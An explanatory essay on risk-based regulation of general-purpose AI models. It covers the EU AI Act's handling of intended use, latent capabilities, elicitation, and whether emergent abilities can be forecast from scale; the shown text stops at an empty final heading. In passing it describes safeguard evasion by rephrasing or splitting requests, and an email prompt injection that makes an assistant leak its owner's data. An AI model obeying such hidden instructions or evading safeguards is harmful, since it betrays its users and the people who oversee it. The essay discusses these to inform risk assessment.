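# Risk-based governance of general-purpose AI models: why latent capabilities make risk hard to assess before release

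## Risk-based rules, general-purpose models and latent capabilities

Risk-based governance sets stricter rules for products that may do more harm. Regulators use it for food, medicines and banks, and the European Union built its AI Act of 2024 around it. For a new product, someone has to estimate the harm before the product reaches its users. This is difficult for general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Testers may look for a dangerous ability, see no sign of it and approve the release, and users may then bring the ability out by asking differently. A latent capability is an ability that has not appeared under the conditions tried so far but that people can draw out of a model with modest effort.

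### Risk and the rules that follow from it

ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish international technical standards, define risk in *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of it. The probability depends on how much contact people have with the hazard, whether something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* contains almost the same definition of risk. ISO and IEC also warn that the public tends to understand "safe" as protected from all hazards, when it only means protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm. This difference matters more for a language model than for a helmet.

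A rule is risk-based if its demands rise with the risk. The EU's legislators wrote in *Recital 26* of the AI Act that the type and content of the rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks. So the Act bans some practices, puts requirements on high-risk systems and leaves most other AI unregulated. In *Risk levels*, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur lists spam filters and AI in computer games among the uses that face few rules or none. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that the term can also describe regulation that officials develop with risk-management tools, such as cost-benefit analysis.

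*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists five tasks for a risk-based regulator, taken from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: identify who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. EU meat inspection is a clear example. The risk is to public health and is measured by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*, and an animal or carcass with a warning sign goes on to further examination. Inspectors know what they are looking for and have a test that finds it. Fry objects that some AI technologies do not pose risks in this sense, because nobody can calculate how likely or how large the harm would be. If this is true of a given model, its risk category reflects a judgment rather than a measurement. How often it is true depends on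 how far testing can narrow the uncertainty.

Risk management is the work of bringing the likelihood and severity of harm down to an acceptable level. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide it into five steps:

1. **Planning** fixes the scope, the objectives and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
2. **Identification** produces a list of what could go wrong. For a language model, one entry might be that a criminal uses it to find flaws in a bank's software.
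3. **Analysis** puts a likelihood and a severity on each entry.
4. **Evaluation** compares those estimates with the criteria from the planning step, and the organisation decides whether to accept the risk.
5. **Mitigation** reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

Older industries can set numerical risk criteria. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues report, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly work without such figures. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger protective measures, and so use what a model can do as a stand-in for the harm it may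 cause. Ziosi and colleagues criticize this approach for neglecting context, such as who the attackers are. It also makes risk assessment depend heavily on the capability tests. If testers miss an ability, they also miss the risk it creates, and the error carries into every later step.

### How a general-purpose model gets its abilities

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, learns its abilities from broad data rather than having programmers write them in one by one. It can do many different tasks, so companies can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how these abilities arise.

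In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a network of simple connected units. When the output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are the model's parameters. This goes on for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model learns whatever patterns help to reduce its errors. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers may also reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, which teaches the model to follow instructions and decline some requests.

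After training, people steer the model with a prompt, the text they give it to respond to. Changing the prompt changes the output but not the parameters. Developers can also put the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop, so that it can browse the web or run code over many steps. A test result therefore always depends on the particular prompt, tools and amount of effort used, as well as on the model.

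### Why a model fails a test

Suppose a tester asks a model to find the flaw in a piece of banking software, and the answer is useless. The model may lack the ability, in which case no prompt, tool or modest amount of extra training would have enabled it to find the flaw. The ability may be latent, and the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Or the model may have the ability, but a safeguard is blocking it. Safeguards reduce risk without removing the capability, for example by training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who has access. A refusal is often easy to spot, but a vague or half-finished answer may look just like a lack of ability.

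The risk differs in each case. If the model lacks the ability, it adds little danger by this route. If the ability is latent, the danger depends on whether some user finds the approach that the tester missed, and users have more time than testers and far outnumber them. If a safeguard is blocking the ability, the danger depends on how well the safeguard holds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and alter them, and the developer cannot recall such a model.

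To tell these cases apart, testers use elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance on a task. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different ways of prompting, steering or fine-tuning can expose different fractions of a model's latent behaviour. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what better elicitation would have shown. The line between latent and absent capabilities is not sharp, because enough fine-tuning teaches the model something new. This is why the definition specifies "modest effort", although what counts as modest is different for a teenager and an intelligence agency.

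*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports an account from philosophy on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it), and a test observes only performance.

Then there is propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts the contrast simply: capability is what a system can do, propensity what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For capability they start from a standard model in the theory of testing:

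P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always increases it. With a propensity, too much can hurt as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, which gives a hill-shaped curve with a band of good values in the middle.

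Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A strongly risk-seeking model picks the 1% chance of $500, and a very cautious one picks the certain $10. Both get the question wrong, even if they can do the arithmetic. The researchers pushed six families of language models towards one tendency or its opposite, and found that measures of propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone.

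A model's capabilities and tendencies both matter to a risk assessor. Capability is the main thing to measure when the concern is misuse, because the user supplies the bad intention, but tendencies matter much more when the concern is what a model will do unsupervised. The two also get mixed up in testing, since a model may be able to solve a problem but habitually answer in a way that keeps it from doing so. This is roughly what happened in the best-known case of a latent capability.

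### The step-by-step prompt

On March 15, 2022, OpenAI announced new features for text-davinci-002, then the latest version of its language model GPT-3. In April and May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested the model on MultiArith, a set of school word problems that take several steps. In a typical problem, somebody buys two country albums and three pop albums with six songs on each, and the model has to work out the total number of songs. When the researchers asked for the answer directly, the model got 17.7% of the problems right.

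They then added one sentence, "Let's think step by step." The model first received the question followed by that sentence, and wrote out some reasoning (two times six is 12, three times six is 18, and so on). It then received the question again, with its reasoning and an opening such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and completed the line with a number. Accuracy rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The researchers did no further training and included no worked examples in the prompt.

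Accuracy depended a good deal on the wording. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% on MultiArith, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. The method also didn't help on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the apparent gains probably came from fixing the answer format rather than from reasoning. In a task about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the direct question scored 12.8% with one phrasing of the request for an answer and 53.8% with another. Since there are only two possible answers, the lower figure probably reflects trouble with the format. On MultiArith, the same change of phrasing raised the direct score only to 22.7%, so the gain from reasoning there is real.

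Kojima and colleagues ran the same problems on older and smaller models, and the results begin to show the difference between an absent ability and a latent one. The table gives the percentage of MultiArith problems each model solved. The first four columns are versions of the original GPT-3, by number of parameters.

| Prompt | 0.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | text-davinci-002 |
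|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples with answers | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 4.3 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 44.3 | 93.0 |

All four versions of the original GPT-3 performed similarly poorly when given only the question. A tester who used only that prompt would have had no reason to single out the largest version, which solved 44.3% of the questions when its prompt included examples with the reasoning written out. The three smaller versions stayed below 7% with every prompt. This suggests that they lack the capability, but it doesn't prove it, because only four ways of prompting were tested.

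The idea behind the trick was already in print before the release. As Kojima and colleagues acknowledge, Reynolds and McDonell showed in 2021 that a similar sentence, about splitting the problem into steps, helped with a simple arithmetic problem, but they did not measure its effect across a range of tasks. Prompting with that sentence gave a score of 72.2% on MultiArith. An assessor in early 2022 could have read about the idea and still not have thought to include it in the test.

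Developers have since trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these models reasoning systems. Testers no longer need to know a special prompt to elicit these steps, so this particular gap has largely closed. However, this is little evidence about gaps that nobody has found yet.

### Reading a test that found nothing

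A model's failure on a test is still evidence about its capabilities. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of them from the European AI Office, propose in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* starting with cheap, simplified tests, because a model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one. In HonestCyberEval, one of their examples, the model receives the exact sections of code where the test's designers inserted a flaw. If it cannot find the flaw there, it is unlikely to find one in a large codebase with no hints. When the cheap tests are inconclusive or worrying, assessors move to harder and costlier ones until they have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk.

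This is sensible, but it assumes that the easy test brought out the ability. With the plain prompt, text-davinci-002 failed more than four in five school word problems. An evaluator might naturally have concluded, wrongly, that it could not solve harder ones. Tests can also err in the other direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

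Running more tests of the same kind does not remove the difficulty. *Unexpected capabilities*, by the think tank CFG, gives the hypothetical example of a hundred tests designed to catch a model lying. A single lie would be strong evidence that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers would show only that it did not lie in those hundred situations, and nobody has a full list of the others. Several developers faced this kind of uncertainty in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

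## Classifying risk by intended use

Nobody can test a product in every situation, so product-safety rules start from what the product is for. The maker states the intended purpose, works out how people might misuse the product, lists the hazards in both cases and takes on duties that match the risk. A chair maker, for example, has to consider that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, but doesn't have to consider far-fetched uses. This works because you can infer a good deal about what most products can do from their purpose, which is much harder with a general-purpose AI model.

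### The draft of 2021

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, applied this method to AI. The EU already regulated machinery, medical devices and toys in a similar way, and the term "intended purpose" comes from those laws, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. In the draft, the term means the provider's intended use of the system, including the context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

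In its summary of the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the Commission sorted the risks of "specific uses of AI" into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. A system's level depended on its purpose. Some kinds of social scoring by public authorities were unacceptable. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose appeared on a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. Providers of chatbots mostly had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine. The Commission could add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas and only if they were at least as risky as those already there. Officials therefore judged the risk of whole classes of use first, in advance, and only providers of high-risk systems had to make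 a detailed assessment of their own.

A tool that ranks job applications, for example, is high-risk because the list includes systems for "screening or filtering applications". Under the draft's Article 9, which the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reproduces, the provider must then identify, estimate and reduce the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The tool may have learned from past hiring decisions to mark down women, or recruiters may stop reading the applications it ranks low. An employer might also misuse the scores to decide on promotions. To test for bias against women, the provider can score pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the difference with a limit set beforehand. The provider must also collect data after release and update the assessment. It may still do all this badly, but because it knows the tool's intended use, it knows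 roughly what to look for.

Suppose a developer sells a language model as an assistant for writing and answering questions. That purpose is not on the list, so the developer has to do little more than tell users that they are talking to a machine. If a recruiter then pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five, the model does what the screening tool does, but nobody has assessed it for that use. The developer didn't intend this use, and the recruiter hasn't developed anything. The draft's definition of a "user" also excludes anyone acting in a private, non-professional capacity.

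The developer could instead try to list everything people might do with the model. It would then have to repeat the CV exercise for exam marking, credit scoring, asylum claims and so on, each time without knowing who would use the model, on whom or in which country.

The clause on foreseeable misuse doesn't solve this problem, because it applied only to systems already in the high-risk tier, and a developer can foresee misuse only of abilities it knows about or suspects. Under the draft, tests also did not have to go beyond what the intended purpose required. That limit is reasonable for a CV tool, which doesn't need to be tested for the ability to write malware. But it would let the provider of a language model skip the tests most likely to reveal a latent capability. For example, OpenAI could have tested text-davinci-002 thoroughly as a writing aid without trying the step-by-step prompt.

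### How general-purpose models got their own chapter

The EU's member states noticed the problem early. In November 2021 the Council of the European Union (2021), made up of their ministers, circulated a compromise text with a new Article 52a. The article stated that general-purpose AI systems have no intended purpose in the sense of the Act, and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. This was consistent with the Act's approach, in which a system's purpose determines its risk tier and the tier determines its duties, but it gave the most flexible systems the lightest rules.

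The Council changed its position in 2022. *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) describes how the Council developed new Articles 4a to 4c between May and December. Under these articles, general-purpose systems that "may be used" for high-risk purposes would have to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would decide later. A provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, days before the ministers agreed on this text.

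*ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, February 2023) explained why the use tiers fit general-purpose systems like ChatGPT badly. ChatGPT had no particular context of use, and it had gained 100 million active users within months. Under one reading of the Council's text, the high-risk duties would begin only when somebody put the system to a high-risk use. That would be too late, because any bias or privacy violation in the training data would already have spread into many applications. Under the other reading, every such system was high-risk because nobody could rule out a high-risk use, which might impose heavy rules on people writing film reviews. The opt-out gave providers almost no incentive to address safety from the start.

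Helberger and Diakopoulos also doubted that anyone could predict the risks. Parliament had reportedly just suggested that the high-risk list include AI-generated text that people might mistake for human writing. They replied that authenticity might not be the main problem, and mentioned factual mistakes, overreliance on the system's legal advice and cybersecurity. Meanwhile, companies were writing their own risk tiers into their contracts. OpenAI's terms put extra obligations on uses in healthcare, finance and news, some of which were not on the EU's list, and no regulator checked whether such terms were fair or adequate. Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a separate "general-risk" category, with regular monitoring for systemic risks, similar to what EU law already required of very large online platforms.

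The final law moved partly in this direction. Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on the providers of foundation models, and that December the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Its duties apply whatever a model's intended use, and providers of the most capable models have extra duties. The EU AI Act's definitions now refer to placing "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" on the market, whereas the 2021 draft mentioned only systems. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see this as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. The tiers based on use still apply, so a CV-screening tool built on a language model is still a high-risk system.

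### The case for regulating uses

Hacker, Engel and Mauer argue that regulators should concentrate on concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model, because a developer would find it nearly impossible to assess every possible use of its model.

Latent capabilities strengthen this argument, at least at first, because a developer that doesn't know everything its model can do can't list every use, let alone assess each one. A bank that wants to sort loan applications with the model can test it on that task, and the model's other latent capabilities hardly matter. But this only works for organisations that regulators can find and inspect, which excludes users such as fraudsters, who won't submit risk assessments. Hacker and colleagues also concede that the companies deploying a model may lack insight into it. Testing the model for a short list of especially dangerous abilities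 is a middle course between assessing every use and assessing none. Latent capabilities make these tests unreliable, but the tests are still feasible, unlike listing every use.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, you cannot say whether a model is safe without specifying the context. Their best example is a phishing email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. Plenty of honest emails look just like it. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it. To stop a model from ever helping with phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

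They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Research they cite found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. So they would put most defences at the point where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they allow exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

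The argument about emails is hard to dispute, but everybody knows that language models can write emails, and defenders have had a couple of decades to improve their scanners. If the dangerous ability is latent, defenders don't know what to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this by proposing to keep red teaming, in which people deliberately try to misuse a system, but use it as an early warning of what attackers can newly do. For example, it might show that a model can now run a whole hacking operation, from studying the victim's social media profiles to hiding the traces afterwards.

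This is a sensible use of red teaming, but it means that assessing risk again depends on examining the model. Someone has to elicit the ability before attackers do, and may fail. Narayanan and Kapoor also recognize that developers might not try very hard, because a company that builds the best possible attack tool from its own model may discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to release the model knowing about it. They therefore propose that outsiders lead the work.

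Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. This seems right, and most of the remaining disagreement is about which harms to address at each level.

### The case for regulating models as well

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the best-known case for regulating the models themselves. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper focused on highly capable foundation models that could seriously endanger public safety, and gave three reasons why sector-specific rules would not be enough.

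One difficulty is called the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, and there are far too many possible tasks to test every one. People may later discover such an ability outside hospitals, power stations and other settings that sector regulators oversee.

The deployment safety problem is that safeguards can fail. Attackers can get around safeguards by rephrasing their requests, or by hiding instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends the owner's data to the attacker. Developers will also find it hard to design safeguards against the misuse of an ability they don't know about.

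The proliferation problem is that models spread after they are released. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites. In March, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. People may discover a model's dangerous ability only after the model has spread in a similar way.

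Anderljung and colleagues accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor would later argue. They write that the harm in an output may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development, and give the example of advertising copy, which is useful to both companies and propagandists. They draw a different conclusion because they are concerned with other harms, such as new kinds of weapons, for which there may be no defence comparable to a spam filter for harmful email.

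Anderljung and colleagues would require developers to assess their models for dangerous abilities, but developers can miss those abilities, so a dangerous model may still pass. They address this problem in two ways. They would apply the rules to models that *could* have dangerous abilities, without waiting for proof, and they suggest the amount of computation used in training as a first way to identify them. They would also have developers repeat the assessment when new information emerges after release. Both ideas help, but some harmless models will face strict rules, and repeating an assessment does little good if the model's parameters are already public. Anderljung and colleagues also admit that their definition of the models covered is not precise enough for a law.

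Another argument for rules on models concerns ordinary uses rather than weapons or hacking. A start-up might build its CV-screening tool on another company's language model, then find through the paired-CV test that the model marks down women. It can change the prompt or adjust the scores, but it usually can't examine the training data or retrain the model, and many other firms may be working around the same fault. Helberger and Diakopoulos note that such firms may be unable to meet their own legal obligations, for instance on data quality, unless the provider cooperates. Only the developer can fix the fault for everyone at once, but it may not know about the fault until someone tests the model on CVs, so the developer and the firms using its model need to share information with each other.

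Rules on uses therefore seem best suited to harms from a known task in the hands of a known organisation. Rules on models make more sense when the fault is in the shared model, or when the person causing the harm is someone no regulator supervises. Latent capabilities matter most in the case of that unsupervised person, which is also where use tiers have least to offer. (Some proposals would regulate the developing company, or the whole system around the model, instead.)

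### What remains unsettled about "intended use"

Assessors still have to say what a model is for, even with a separate chapter in the law. Ziosi and colleagues found in February 2026 that methods for anticipating misuse were still immature, especially for the most advanced models. Most organisations did not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Some developers publish a model's intended uses and limits, but the practice is uneven.

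It is also unclear whose intentions count. Standards for AI risk management assign separate roles to the producer, the provider and the customer, but Microsoft and Google are both producers and providers, and a customer who fine-tunes a model becomes something like a producer. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to record which parts of a product depend on which supplier, or who is responsible for the points where those parts connect. Companies may also describe a product in a way that puts it in a lower-risk category, which is easier when the product has many possible uses.

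Ziosi and colleagues treat the question of how to include unintended uses in risk assessments as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. This is fair for known abilities, where a more diligent company would produce a better list of uses, but it seems too optimistic for latent ones, because even a diligent company can't list the uses of an ability that nobody has found. They also note that mapping the intended uses of a general-purpose model requires attention to its capabilities. In product safety, testers decide which abilities to examine based on the product's intended use. Assessors of a general-purpose model instead need some idea of its abilities before they can write down its uses, and while the model is still in training, they have to get that idea from a forecast.

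## Predicting capabilities from scale

Before training a language model, developers can forecast quite accurately how well it will predict text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pre-training teaches it to give a high probability to the token that comes next. The loss measures how far the model falls short of this. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.9 gives 0.11. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text.

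The average falls smoothly as models get bigger. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, and in its simplest form it is a power law:

loss = (C / c)^(−α)

C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Researchers estimate the positive constants c and α from smaller models. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models, draw a line through their losses and use it to predict the loss of a far more expensive model before paying to train it.

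A model's loss is a poor guide to risk, though, because it averages prediction error over text as varied as recipes, court rulings and computer code. A regulator wants to know whether the model can break into a hospital's network. Predicting success at a particular task like this from the loss is much harder than predicting the loss itself.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with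 around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, and models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

People can easily misread a model's failure on a test. The Word in Context test, for example, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance when its prompt included one example. Its developers plausibly suggested that the model's design might be to blame, and they proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. But more scale turned out to be enough, because Google's later model PaLM scored above chance with much the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute.

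If dangerous abilities also appear suddenly as models grow, a regulator can infer little about the next model from a clean test on today's. Wei and colleagues noted that a test which accepts only a perfect answer could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They didn't think strict scoring explained every jump, since some occurred on tasks that don't require a long, exact answer. They also couldn't use the improving loss to predict the scale at which a jump would come.

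### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the point about scoring much further. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then:

P(whole answer correct) ≈ p^L

As p rises gradually, p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which the researchers admit is not strictly true, but it matches the published jumps quite well.

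They tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Ability seemed to jump as the models got larger when they scored only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. Using many more test questions, they also found that even the small models were right slightly more often than chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect.

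Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one for exact text. The team also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks by applying similarly strict scoring. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities.

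How models are scored explains many of the reported jumps, probably most of them, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training, scoring them by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still rose sharply only once the loss had fallen below a certain point.

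### Why smooth progress is little comfort

Even if scoring explained every jump, a small improvement in a model could still greatly increase the risk a regulator has to assess. An attack on a company's network might take 30 steps and fail if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the attack in 0.90^30, or about 4%, of its attempts. At 95% per step it would complete 21%, and at 99% it would complete 74%. Improving from 90% to 99% per step, a gain of nine percentage points, therefore makes the attack about 17 times as likely to succeed.

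Partial credit is useful for studying how models learn, but most of the harm in this example comes from finished attacks. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) responds to Schaeffer's argument with a similar objection, that the measure people care about is all-or-nothing in many settings that matter for policy.

Small errors in the forecast success rate per step become large errors in the forecast for the whole attack. If forecasters expect 95% per step on a 30-step attack but could be wrong by two percentage points either way, the chance of completing it is anywhere from 11% to 40%. An evaluator testing an earlier model that succeeds 80% of the time at each step would expect about one completed attack in 800 attempts, and would most likely see none in 100. An attacker who can retry without penalty can manage with a much less reliable model,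 since fifty independent attempts at 4% each give almost a 90% chance of at least one success.

In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others, and a model may notice a mistake and go back. A skilled person can also do the one step that the model can't, which makes partial progress dangerous too. The example still suggests measuring steps as well as completed tasks, since an assessor who saw a 90% success rate per step would have much earlier warning than one who waited for a finished attack. But the assessor has to know what the steps are, and a poor prompt can hide a model's ability to do a single step as well as its ability to complete the attack.

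### Attempts at a forecast

If progress on each step of a task is smooth, forecasters might be able to predict that progress and use it to calculate performance on the whole task. Researchers have tried several versions of this approach, with mixed results.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines where predictability is lost, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the probability a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write, was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers considered only the answers on offer and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, the correlation was that strong for only about 40% of the questions.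 Marking the model's top choice right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

A model's score is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. For example, as models grow, the probability of the correct answer might rise from 10% to 20% while that of a tempting wrong answer rises from 5% to 25%. The larger model would then get the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting both probabilities. The Brier score, a gentler scoring rule that gives credit for probabilities that are close, didn't solve this. This complicates the 2023 argument, in which switching to the Brier score made jumps disappear, because a curve without a jump can still be hard to predict.

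Snell and colleagues took on the harder case, where every existing model is still guessing. They found that fine-tuning on a task brings the ability out in weaker models than prompting does, and that more fine-tuning data brings it out in weaker models still. They describe performance with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. They fine-tuned partly trained versions of small models on different amounts of data, and fitted a curve to show how E moves:

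E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

D is the amount of fine-tuning data, and k, α and C are constants to estimate (this α and C are not the ones in the scaling law). The researchers then extrapolated the curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, including MMLU and the school word problems of GSM8K, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases, they could predict the ability using models trained with a quarter of the compute it needed.

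This impressive result bears directly on latent capabilities, because the same small model could be at chance when prompted and above chance after fine-tuning. But fourfold is a short range when each new model may use ten times the compute of the last. The method also needs a test and training examples for each ability, so it only works for dangers that somebody has already thought of. And the researchers chose benchmarks on which they knew larger models would succeed.

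Another approach, used in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024), combines results from about 100 existing public models instead of training new ones. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but a few underlying dimensions of ability account for their performance on many tests. Using these dimensions, Ruan found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be predicted from small models, and predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simple benchmarks. The method could also forecast how much step-by-step prompting would help. Avoiding new training runs makes forecasting much cheaper, but the method assumes that the next model will resemble past ones.

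*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found good overall trends. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a pattern.

Small experimental choices also affected the results. Two research groups had tested models on CommonsenseQA with slightly different setups, including different numbers of answer choices. One found a clean trend, while the other found that scores went up and down. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse the ranking of two sets of training data. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may fix some of these problems. Their data came from fairly small research models, so the 39% figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models.

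Researchers are still trying to predict capabilities from scale. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecasts benchmark results directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high the best models, rather than typical ones, score after fine-tuning and other post-training for a given amount of pre-training compute. This is closer to what a regulator would want to know. The paper still describes forecasts for individual tasks as much noisier than those for loss, and notes that post-training can change performance considerably without any extra pre-training. Estimates of the highest scores therefore need updating whenever developers find better post-training methods.

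Forecasts seem to work best for averages over many tasks and for abilities that current models already show to some degree. But a regulator worried about latent capabilities needs a forecast for one specific ability that no model has yet shown.

### A measured jump in 2026

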